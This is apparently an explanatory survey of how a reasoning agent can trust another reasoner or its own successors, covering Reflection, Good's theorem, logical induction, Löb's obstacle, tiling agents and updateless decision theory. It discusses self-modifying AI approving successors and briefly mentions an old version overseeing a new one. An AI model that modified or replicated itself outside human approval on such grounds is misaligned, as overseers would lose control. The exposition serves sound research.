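Here *D*ᵣ is the average amount by which the agent expects *r* to exceed the credence its later evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you, even if he is guessing. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. So *D*₁ is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and learning that you will become certain of heads should move you to 0.95 now. For LSQ, on the simplest version of the story, the correction removes the drug's whole effect, and the prediction that you will believe you can fly is no evidence about whether you can.

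Van Fraassen's Dutch book can exploit agents that violate Reflection, but Briggs argues that this doesn't make them incoherent. An agent that plans to break Bayes' rule has earlier and later credences that don't fit together, while one that violates Reflection merely suspects that it will break the rule, which Briggs calls *self-doubt*. Someone who might be drugged tonight should suspect this, even though a bookie could profit from it.

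The account doesn't cover an agent that thinks its updating rule is the problem. Briggs assumes that agents can reasonably be certain that conditioning is the right way to update. In one counterexample, a university might change a student's standards of evidence. Briggs can treat the student's education as an improvement if it makes her sensitive to evidence she used to miss, but not if it gives her good reason to question conditioning itself. If A wants B because B updates by another rule, Qualified Reflection doesn't apply, and A needs another way to estimate the reliability of B's outputs.

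### Why free information is worth having

Once A can run B, it can look at B's output before deciding what to believe and do, instead of guessing what the output will be. In a 1967 paper, the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking first never lowers expected utility if it takes no time or other resources. Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931.

Suppose A has a credence of 0.5 in rain and is offered an even bet of $1 on rain. A expects to gain nothing from betting. B outputs either 0.99 or 0.01, with equal probability, and its output favors the correct answer 80% of the time. If A looks at B's output first, it can take the bet when B outputs 0.99 and decline when B outputs 0.01. When A bets, it expects to win 80 − 20 = 60 cents, and it bets half the time, so looking is worth 30 cents.

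In general, let the available acts be *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and the possible observations *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. Good's theorem is the inequality

∑ₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) maxⱼ *EU*(*a*ⱼ | *E*ₖ) ≥ maxⱼ ∑ₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) *EU*(*a*ⱼ | *E*ₖ).

On the right, the agent chooses one act for all observations, while on the left it chooses the best act for each. Choosing separately can't do worse for any observation, so it can't do worse on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with a government that replaces a single national tax regime with the best available regime for each state. No state does worse, so the total can't fall.

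The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning. It also assumes that looking requires no money or time, sacrifices no other opportunity, and doesn't affect the events on which the payoffs depend. The possible observations must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the agent must learn exactly which one occurred.

When these assumptions fail, odd cases arise. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which you choose between reading a crime novel and a biography. You would enjoy the novel more as long as you don't know who the villain is, so reading a free plot summary before choosing would spoil it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the traditional Bayesian answer that such exceptions arise only because learning has a hidden drawback. This fits the novel well, because the summary destroys the suspense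 you wanted.

It fits less well with Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock, which has one hand and 60 possible positions. At a glance, you can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points to 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you come to favour "even" when the truth is "odd". When the hand points to an even number, you come to favour "odd". Suppose bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay $1. You would refuse both before looking, but buy the wrong one after looking. You know this in advance, so you should not look.

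The clock case depends on an observer that can't tell exactly what it has learned. A program that reads B's output digit by digit doesn't have this problem. Uncertain evidence doesn't always cause trouble either. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to agents that update by Jeffrey's rule. But *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele) shows that the theorem fails for agents whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers, under the existing decision theories for such agents. If A's credence in rain were the range from 0.3 to 0.7, it couldn't rely on Good's proof.

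### Consulting B and adopting B

Good's proof also applies to the choice between consulting B and adopting it. If A adopts B, A will respond to each output in the way that is best according to B's credences. If A consults B, A will condition on the output and then respond in the way that is best according to its own updated credences. Judged by A's current credences, the second response is at least as good whatever B outputs. So A expects consulting to do at least as well as adopting, provided that consulting takes no time or other resources and A can do the conditioning.

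In the example, A knows that an output of 0.99 is right only 80% of the time. If A adopts B's numbers, it expects a Brier loss of 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99², or about 0.196. If A instead reads 0.99 as 0.8 and 0.01 as 0.2, it expects a loss of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16.

| What A does | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Adopts B's numbers | 0.196 | 0.93 |
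| Reads B's 0.99 as 0.8 and its 0.01 as 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Adopting B is better than ignoring it by the Brier score but worse by the logarithmic score, which penalizes B by 4.61 each time it gives a probability of only 0.01 to what happens. The scores can rank these two options differently because A doesn't trust B in Dorst and colleagues' sense. If A learned that B's credence was at least 0.99, A's own credence would be only 0.8. Consulting B does best on both scores.

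Treating B's 0.99 as 0.8 is the same kind of correction as Distorted Reflection, with B in place of the later self and a *D* of 0.19. Compared with adopting B's 0.99 unchanged, this correction gains 0.19², or about 0.036, per claim.

A can consult B and still use evidence that B ignores. Suppose the barometer has moved A's probability of a wet day to 0.7, and B is right 80% of the time on both wet and dry days, whatever the barometer shows. If B outputs 0.99, A moves to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. If B outputs 0.01, A moves to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. By using both sources, A expects a Brier loss of 0.143, compared with 0.16 if it relied only on B's corrected outputs.

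A could get some of these benefits by adopting an improved B, a program that runs B and changes every 0.99 to 0.8. But A would lose the ability to notice when the correction no longer fits. If B's accuracy fell to 50% in winter, the improved program would have an average Brier loss of 0.34. An agent still consulting B could see the failures in its log and go back to 0.5, for a loss of 0.25.

The case for consulting weakens when A can't do the conditioning that Good's proof requires. Suppose that B is right 99% of the time when it outputs 0.99 or 0.01, but A keeps treating it as 80% reliable. A's average loss would be 0.046, compared with only 0.0099 if it adopted B's numbers. The difference is again about 0.036, but now it favours adopting. So an agent that expects to misread a good adviser has a reason to let the adviser decide.

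Consulting B may also take too much time or memory. If A must issue a storm warning within a minute of receiving B's output but needs an hour to interpret it, the interpretation will come too late. A may have memory for only one of the two programs. Or B's advantage may come from thousands of small judgements about what to compute next, and a slower process that checked each one would lose the speed that made B useful. If A gains only 0.036 per claim by interpreting the outputs itself, even a small delay can outweigh that gain. In these cases A must either adopt B, perhaps with a fixed correction, or do without it.

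### Trusting a process instead of whatever comes next

An agent that adopts B also gives up the continuity between its earlier and later beliefs. This matters especially to a radical probabilist, who accepts changes of belief that no earlier plan allowed for. Without Bayes' rule to separate good changes from bad ones, it is unclear why such an agent should ever reject a change.

Demski considers a pill that alters beliefs. Someone who takes it may have coherent credences before and after, and Jeffrey's two remaining assumptions don't forbid the change. Yet knowing that she will soon hold the new beliefs gives her no reason to adopt them now. Demski answers that a radical probabilist has some conception of a *virtuous epistemic process* and trusts the next output of that process, rather than whatever it will believe next. If something disrupts the process, the agent needs a separate reason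 to trust the result.

On this view, a whole sequence of beliefs can be rational or irrational, as a single belief state can. Suppose one rational agent has the successive credences *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, and another has *Q*₁, *Q*₂, *Q*₃. The sequence *P*₁, *P*₂, *Q*₃ may be irrational, even though each of its members belongs to a rational sequence.

Carnap's methods for drawing marbles provide an example. Let *P* use λ = 2 and *Q* the more cautious λ = 8, and suppose the first two marbles are red. These are their credences that the next marble will be red:

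| Marbles drawn so far | *P* | *Q* | *P*, then a switch to *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One red | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Two red | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both agents become more confident of red after each red marble. The agent that switches methods becomes less confident after the second one, even though neither method ever lowers confidence in red after a red marble.

The switch also violates the martingale property. After one red marble, *P* assigns a probability of 2/3 to the second marble being red, and the same to the third. *Q*'s credence in a red third marble would be 0.60 if the second is red and 0.50 if it is white. Weighted by *P*'s probabilities, the average is 0.57, so an agent that plans to switch expects its credence to fall by 0.10 for no reason that it recognises. A bookie who knows the plan can use the two certificates to profit from it.

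This doesn't rule out every switch. *P* has seen the same marbles as *Q* and can calculate *Q*'s credences for itself, so *Q*'s output gives it no new information. But if *Q* had examined the urn, *P* might have good reason to defer to *Q*'s credence. *P* would then expect that credence to average 2/3, and a planned switch would preserve the martingale property.

What makes a process virtuous remains unclear. One reader asked how the idea followed from Jeffrey's assumptions, and whether an agent's notion of virtue could be so loose that the agent trusted anything it came to believe. Demski replied that the idea didn't follow from the assumptions but was what he saw as the sensible interpretation of them, and he agreed that it needed more development. The distinction between B and a belief-altering pill is sound, but the agent has to supply the standard for drawing it.

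### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

Logical induction gives a more precise account of a process that learns to trust itself. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to design a reasoner that could assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hadn't yet had time to prove or refute. An ordinary Bayesian can't do this. Every arithmetical truth follows from any other truth, so the laws of probability require her to be as sure of the correct value of the 87,653rd digit of π as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

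A *logical inductor* revises its probabilities day by day as a slow deductive process produces theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues treat its probability for each sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies that a computer can carry out in *polynomial time* (roughly, the computation stays manageable as the days pass). The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book, since a bookie who knew a theorem that the reasoner had missed could always make some money.

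Garrabrant and colleagues derive many kinds of good behaviour from this one criterion. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each of them being a 7. If it priced these claims at 20% for long enough, a trader could get rich by selling them.

They also wanted the reasoner to expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. Section 4.12 of the paper includes a version of the martingale property: on day *n*, a logical inductor's probability for a sentence approximately equals the probability it expects to assign on a chosen later day, and the approximation improves as *n* grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this isn't enough for trust. A reasoner that assigns a sentence a probability of 0.5 could satisfy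 the property while expecting its later beliefs to be wrong, like the agent that was sure it would become certain and mistaken.

The obvious way to express trust is to require, for any later day *m*,

*P*ₙ(φ | *P*ₘ(φ) = *p*) = *p*.

This is Reflection applied to mathematical sentences. But a sentence can refer to the reasoner's own probabilities. Let χ be the sentence "on day *m*, the reasoner gives χ a probability below 0.5". If χ's probability on day *m* is below 0.5, say 0.4, then χ is true, so the conditional probability on the left should be 1 instead of 0.4. If χ's probability is 0.5 or higher, χ is false, and the left side should be 0. No value of *p* satisfies the requirement.

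The self-trust theorem avoids the paradox by letting the reasoner see its later probabilities only with limited precision. Choose a threshold *p* and a small margin δ. Let *I* be 0 if the later probability of φ is at most *p*, and 1 if it is above *p* + δ. In between, let it rise steadily from 0 to 1. Write **1**(φ) for the quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then the reasoner's expectations on day *n* satisfy

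*E*ₙ(**1**(φ) × *I*) ≳ *p* × *E*ₙ(*I*),

where ≳ means that the left side falls short by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In other words, among the cases where its later probability for φ is clearly above *p*, the reasoner expects φ to be true at least a fraction *p* of the time. This has the same one-sided form as the trust condition of Dorst and colleagues.

With *p* = 0.5, the sentence χ no longer causes trouble. It is false whenever *I* is positive, so the left side is zero, and the theorem requires the reasoner to expect *I* to be close to zero. This is reasonable because the price of such sentences settles near 0.5. A trader could profit by buying them if the price stayed well below 0.5, since they would then be true, or by selling them if it stayed well above, since they would then be false. If the price ends up at 0.5001 and δ is 0.01, *I* is only 0.01, whereas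 with a sharp threshold it would be 1.

This result shows that self-trust and self-reference are compatible, but it guarantees little about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, with guarantees that hold only in the long run. *Logical Induction* includes a theorem that a logical inductor remains one even if its beliefs are completely different on finitely many days. For example, setting all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day would not violate the logical induction criterion.

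The criterion therefore can't rule out the spliced sequence. If *P* and *Q* are both logical inductors, then *P*₁, *P*₂, *Q*₃, *Q*₄ and so on is also a logical inductor, because it differs from *Q* on only two days. Switching after day 2 preserves the guarantees for the distant future, but those guarantees don't ensure that *Q*'s beliefs on day 3 will be better than *P*'s.

### Does the trust extend to other reasoners?

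Demski says that a logical inductor need not, in general, defer to another that has computed for much longer. He thinks that two inductors eventually have reason to trust each other on matters where they get enough feedback, although he bases this on an unpublished theorem. He sees no reason for such trust on sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, however long the other inductor has been computing.

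This limit fits the published results. For an undecidable sentence, the criterion forces an inductor's probability to settle strictly between 0 and 1, but two inductors may settle on different values. No theorem will ever show which value was closer, so neither inductor can build a record that the other could learn from. A therefore has reason to trust B about factoring, where A can check the answers, but to withhold trust on questions that nothing will ever settle.

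Demski notes that an inductor's trust in itself also has limits. It applies to the inductor as a mathematical object, a sequence of probabilities that a certain program defines. It doesn't extend to what a computer running that program outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might have corrupted the computation.

The commenter who called the Dutch book fragile doubts that an inductor has beliefs about itself as itself. It can reason about the program that we know to be its own, and can come to believe that this program gives reliable results, but it doesn't know that it is the one running the program. In the commenter's view, it therefore comes to trust its own program only the way it might trust another inductor's.

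Demski agrees that this is a philosophical problem but doesn't think it prevents the theory from being useful. The commenter accepts this, adding that an inductor can follow a virtuous process in practice without understanding that it does. But if the doubt is right, an inductor has no first-person reason to prefer its own later beliefs to B's. It has to judge both as the outputs of programs, using what it can learn about how each program performs.

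## What stops an agent from proving that its successor reasons soundly?

So far A has judged B by its record, and that judgement can be wrong. A stricter agent would act only on proofs. Suppose A now operates the harbour's flood gate and opens it only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that opening it is safe in the current conditions. A is considering building a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Building the successor is also an action, so A must first prove that building it is safe.

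An agent can't prove that its successor reasons soundly by working out every decision the successor will make, because an agent that could do that would have no use for a faster successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) turns this into a requirement on theories of self-modification, called the *Vingean principle* after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent must be able to approve a successor whose particular conclusions it can't predict, by reasoning about the successor's general properties.

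A already knows that the successor will open the gate only after proving that it is safe. But A can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If it could, it could conclude that every opening will be safe without knowing when any of them will happen.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

Let T be A's axioms and rules of proof, and suppose that the successor uses T as well. Write □φ for "T proves φ". For each claim φ about the gate, A wants to prove □φ → φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. This seems a modest thing to ask of an agent that already acts on whatever T proves. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any T strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic,

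if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So A can prove that its successor would be right about φ only if T proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that T is consistent, and T can prove this only if it also proves the contradiction.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then φ". The argument has five steps.

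1. Suppose T proves L. Since L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", T proves that too.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L.
3. From these two results, T can derive φ. So if T proves L, it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. Now suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this gives T a proof of "if T proves L, then φ".
5. But that is L. So T has proved L, can prove that it has done so, and can therefore derive φ.

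Suppose φ is "opening the gate in a northerly gale is safe", and T can neither prove nor refute it. The successor will then never prove φ, so it will never open the gate in a northerly gale. A would be right to trust the successor in this case, but can't prove that this trust is justified. If T can prove φ, then A can also prove □φ → φ. But the five steps turn any proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ, so A would be doing the work it wanted to leave to the successor.

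A successor is even harder to approve if it uses a system T′ that contains all of T's axioms and some new ones. Every proof in T is also a proof in T′, so if A could prove that everything T′ proves is true, it could also prove this about T, which Löb's theorem rules out. A would also need a reason to believe the new axioms.

The difficulty also arises when an agent isn't building a successor. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may perform an action only once it has verified a certain claim. A second machine, which uses the same axioms, reports that it has proved the claim. The first machine can't infer from this that the claim is true, so it has to get the proof and check it. Even if the first machine itself proves that a proof of the claim exists, it still can't act without having that proof.

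Weaver notes that a more permissive rule would handle both cases. The machine could act whenever it knows that the claim is provable. But this wouldn't help A approve a successor that follows the same rule, because A would need to show that whatever T proves to be provable really is provable, and Löb's theorem applies to that claim too. Weaver's fuller remedy extends arithmetic with a predicate for what the system may assert. He argues that any such system effectively verifies its own soundness if its arithmetic is sound.

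Theories that describe knowledge without mentioning proofs have a similar problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model what agents know and believe. If the agents can form self-referential sentences like L, these logics become inconsistent. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

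Löb's theorem can also help programs rely on each other. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose two copies of FairBot play each other, and let φ be "both cooperate". If T proves φ, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes φ true. So T proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ, so both copies cooperate. This argument works because the programs respond to the proof by making φ true. A cannot use it, because proving that the gate is safe to open has no effect on the tide.

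### Successors that trust a little less

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post about this problem, states roughly that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. So A could start with more axioms than it needs and build successors with fewer. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the claim that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the claim that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 replacements, the agent in charge uses T₀ and can approve only something weaker. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, though it may search for proofs faster.

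Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve building very similar agents, which in turn approve others like themselves. They called these *tiling agents* because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor, and they described technical ways to keep it repeating.

One way around Löb's theorem is an infinite sequence of systems in which system *n* trusts system *n* + 1 as long as none of the first *n* possible proofs derives a contradiction from the standard axioms of set theory. Each system can check this by examining finitely many proofs, so if set theory is consistent, every agent in the sequence can approve its successor. The theorem doesn't apply because no agent can prove that the condition holds for every *n*. But A's trust then depends on a search for contradictions in set theory, which gives A no evidence about whether its successor understands floods.

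Another remedy, *parametric polymorphism*, adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. In a simple version, A may take an action if it can prove that the gate will be safe for the next κ steps. If a successor with the same rule proves safety for κ steps, A trusts that proof for only κ − 1 steps after the handover. A itself makes sure that the step before the handover is safe, which brings the total back to κ and lets A approve the successor. The successor can approve the next one in the same way.

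A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that the agents in such a chain never discover anything about κ, including that it is too small, so they can always build another successor. However, A can't prove that the gate will be safe for even one step, since it can't rule out that κ is zero. Someone outside the system can see that the argument works for every value of κ and conclude that the gate will stay safe, but A can't draw this conclusion.

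Theorists are still looking for simpler remedies. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program fails to prove its own safety, but a small change to the set-up lets it trust itself.

Even if A could trust a copy of itself, it would have no general method for judging other candidates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theory of computation to study agents that change themselves only after checking the change. No checker can be right about every candidate. Suppose A had a program that always determined correctly whether a candidate would improve on A. One could then write a candidate that runs this program on its own code, performs worse than A if the program approves it, and performs better than A if the program rejects it, so the program would be wrong either way. This is less of a problem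 for A than Löb's theorem, which prevents A from approving even an exact copy of itself, because A needs only one good successor and can ignore any candidate it doesn't understand.

### Why probabilities help

Practical AI systems don't act only on proofs. In a reply published by Open Philanthropy, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, explained why people study agents that do. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he expected any general intelligence to face problems in which it couldn't deduce everything it needed to know, and he used logic to develop a theory of reasoning under that limit.

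An agent that reasons with probabilities avoids the Löbian obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this 2013 observation to Stuart Armstrong. To see why the obstacle doesn't arise, replace "T proves φ" with "I give φ a probability of at least 0.90", and let L be "if I give L a probability of at least 0.90, then φ".

Step 2 of Löb's proof now needs a small change, because an agent can't know its own probabilities with perfect precision. If it gives L a probability of 0.91, it may be certain only that this probability is at least 0.90. With this margin, step 4 establishes "if I give L a probability of at least 0.91, then φ". This is weaker than L because its condition is harder to meet, so the agent hasn't proved L and step 5 doesn't follow. Any margin above zero has this effect, however small.

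Löb's theorem also fails for a probabilistic agent. Suppose A knows that its probabilities for any claim and its negation add up to 1. It can then be certain that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.90. So it can prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.90, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held, A would have to prove that 0 = 1, but it doesn't. A can therefore be sure that it doesn't believe contradictions, whereas by Gödel's theorem a consistent T can't prove that it never proves one.

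*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, shows that an agent can have detailed beliefs of this kind about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem, from the 1930s, that a language that can express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't.

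Christiano and his co-authors replace truth with probability. Let *P*(φ) be the probability the agent gives to φ, and let *P*("φ") be the agent's own expression for that probability. They require that, for any fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < *P*("φ") < *b*) = 1.

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.70, it must be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.70, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.70. Some coherent set of probabilities has been proved to meet this requirement.

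The agent must then give a probability of exactly 0.5 to "I give this sentence a probability below 0.5", the kind of sentence that ruled out exact Reflection. If it gave any other probability, it would be certain that the sentence was true or certain that it was false. At 0.5, the agent is sure that the sentence's probability is extremely close to 0.5, but not whether it is below 0.5.

Such an agent can trust a copy of itself to within an arbitrarily small margin, which removes the contradiction but doesn't solve A's original problem. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them. Coherent probabilities also give every theorem a probability of 1, so an agent that had them would have nothing to learn from a successor that proves theorems faster. Logical inductors also trust their own later beliefs only approximately, but they can in principle run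 on a computer.

### A decision rule that doesn't want to replace itself

Armstrong showed that the obstacle disappears for probabilistic agents, but he didn't show that any such agent would choose not to modify itself. *Understanding Trust* gives the first proofs of this for agents that maximise expected utility with a particular decision rule. In the paper, one agent *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, and so has no motive to change those properties. Both definitions depend on which modifications are available.

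The rule is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it calculates expected utilities with its prior even after it has learned more.

In the version that Demski and colleagues call UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole *policy* at once, meaning a table with an action for every possible observation. Some of these actions change how the agent will respond later. For each self-modifying policy π, they define an *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behavior without modifying the agent. For example, if a robot following π uses a soldering iron to rewire itself, a robot following eff(π) pretends to do so and then behaves as the rewired robot would have.

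The proof also assumes that the world is fair. This means that an agent's success depends only on its effective behaviour, so nobody rewards it for having a particular kind of processor or for thinking in a particular way. Theorem 1 states that, under this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove it, take any self-modifying policy π. The effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification and produces the same behaviour, so by fairness

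*E*(*u* | the agent follows π) = *E*(*u* | the agent follows eff(π)),

where *u* is the agent's utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that leaves the agent unmodified. The agent might still be indifferent between the two, in which case the theorem doesn't stop it from changing.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust later decisions that it can't foresee, but this agent never has to, because it makes one enormous decision in advance. With the table, A also has no reason to want B. A can't factor 8,051, but a policy that responds to "What is the smallest prime factor of 8,051?" with "83" is one of the tables it can choose from. The proof treats such policies as available and doesn't address whether A could find out which of them is correct.

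In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski had already identified three mistakes in an informal version of this argument. On that version, UDT always takes the actions that are best according to its prior, so no other policy is better and the agent never has a reason to change.

The argument equates what A will do with what A expects to do. If A doesn't know how its later calculations will turn out, it may prefer to commit now to a fairly good choice, even if the choice it would have made later is better. The argument also assumes that A already knows an action's expected value according to the prior, but A may not have finished calculating it, and its estimate in the meantime can be wrong. Finally, the argument assumes that no other policy could have better information. A policy that starts with an hour of factoring can match its answers to the truth in a way that A's present policy can't, so A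 may want to become an agent that thinks for longer. This third mistake matters most for A, because better calculation is its main reason for wanting B's routine.

### The assumptions behind Theorem 3

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, is closer to what the Vingean principle requires, because the agent chooses its response to each observation separately and may be uncertain about its other choices. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then has to press one again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, it expects $4 from red and only $2 from green, so it presses red. An agent that might do this has a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, which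 would choose green both times.

A proof that UDT 1.0 tiles must therefore exclude such cases. Theorem 2 does so by assuming that if any policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's individual actions also looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues concede that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the agent trusts itself because it believes its own decisions are good. Theorem 3 replaces this assumption with five others, under which the agent has to reason about how it makes decisions.

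| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then responding that way anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects a later choice made by maximising expected utility to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could specify now |
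| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also the best one to combine with its present action |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, although it may not know which actions this will lead to |

Demski and colleagues prove from these assumptions that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose A could rewire itself tonight to forecast rain with probability 0.60 if the barometer is falling tomorrow. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as leaving itself alone and forecasting 0.60 tomorrow anyway. That combination can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action tonight and a forecast tomorrow. By Faith in Joint Argmax, A expects to do at least as well if it leaves tomorrow's forecast to a calculation of that best combination. Action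 Coordination implies that the calculation will agree with A's ordinary way of choosing tomorrow, and Knowledge of Decision Procedure implies that A will choose that way. So A gains nothing by fixing the forecast tonight.

This proof fits the Vingean principle better, since A can approve tomorrow's choice without knowing what it will be. But the assumptions exclude most of A's reasons for doubting itself. An agent that fears an overnight fault in its own process, as A did earlier, has a good reason to settle tomorrow's forecast tonight. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agent isn't certain that it will follow its decision procedure.

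Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They expect to be able to relax these limits, though perhaps not entirely for agents that learn, since such agents can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change. They also acknowledge as a weakness that the proof requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 work on probabilistic truth could make that reasoning precise, but no real agent could carry it out.

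They also consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. To satisfy it, an agent must know how good its best later choice will be, or overestimate it. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she has found it. They admit this comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate of its later choice has to be as good as if it already knew the choice.

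### Tiling without unlimited computing power

Demski and colleagues want to remove this weakness with a version of UDT for agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. They start from logical induction, but UDT doesn't fit it easily. A UDT agent acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Keeping to commitments the agent would have made based on those beliefs could be disastrous. A UDT agent also has to consider every observation it might make. If it learns by thinking, each observation would have to include its entire state of belief, but the inductor has not yet assigned a probability to any sentence nearly long enough to list all its probabilities.

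*Understanding Trust* describes Sam Eisenstat's possible solution to this second problem, which adds constraints on an inductor's beliefs about very long sentences so that its changes of mind can count as ordinary Bayesian updates. The paper conjectures that these constraints, together with further conditions, will lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports that Eisenstat also has a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. Demski thinks this area has the clearest open problems, but that researchers could solve all of them without learning much about when people can trust AI systems.

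*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on Theorem 3 but allows the agent to expect somewhat less from its later choice than from the best choice it could specify now. The average shortfall over all the agent's decisions so far tends to zero as it learns. The paper also substitutes a single condition on the inductor for the unlimited reasoning power that the original proof needs in four places.

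This kind of self-trust is more plausible because an agent can acquire it through experience. But the average shortfall can tend to zero while some individual shortfalls stay large. If the shortfall were 1 on the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th decisions and zero on all the others, the average after 10,000 decisions would be 0.0004. If A's 10,000th decision were whether to replace itself, the result about the average would give it little protection.

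### Is this a special problem at all?

Christiano, who helped develop the probabilistic approach, doubts that self-improvement needs its own theory. In his Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. To decide whether to build a successor, the agent has to estimate how good the world would be with that successor in it. This is one more uncertain quantity, and by assumption the agent doesn't predictably overestimate or underestimate it, so it will build the successor when that is a good idea. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can leave it to an AI of that level.

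He also denies that self-trust needs a logical foundation. People trust themselves because they have seen how often they are right, and he thinks an agent should treat its own judgement as it would a wise colleague's, as strong evidence, which other evidence can still outweigh. If an agent learns that it gives a probability of 0.49 to the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 0.5", it can change its mind and believe the sentence. On this view, a method for approving successors is worth having only if it improves the agent's predictions.

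One argument against Christiano is that a long series of self-modifications requires extreme confidence in each one. If an agent changes itself a million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error each time, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Ordinary testing could hardly establish such a low error rate, so the agent might need proofs. Christiano replies that the number of changes that matter is closer to ten. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it could redo the earlier design work. Ten changes with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of about 10%. He adds that the old version can watch the new one at work, and that few programming errors would both leave a system working almost as intended and hide the fault.

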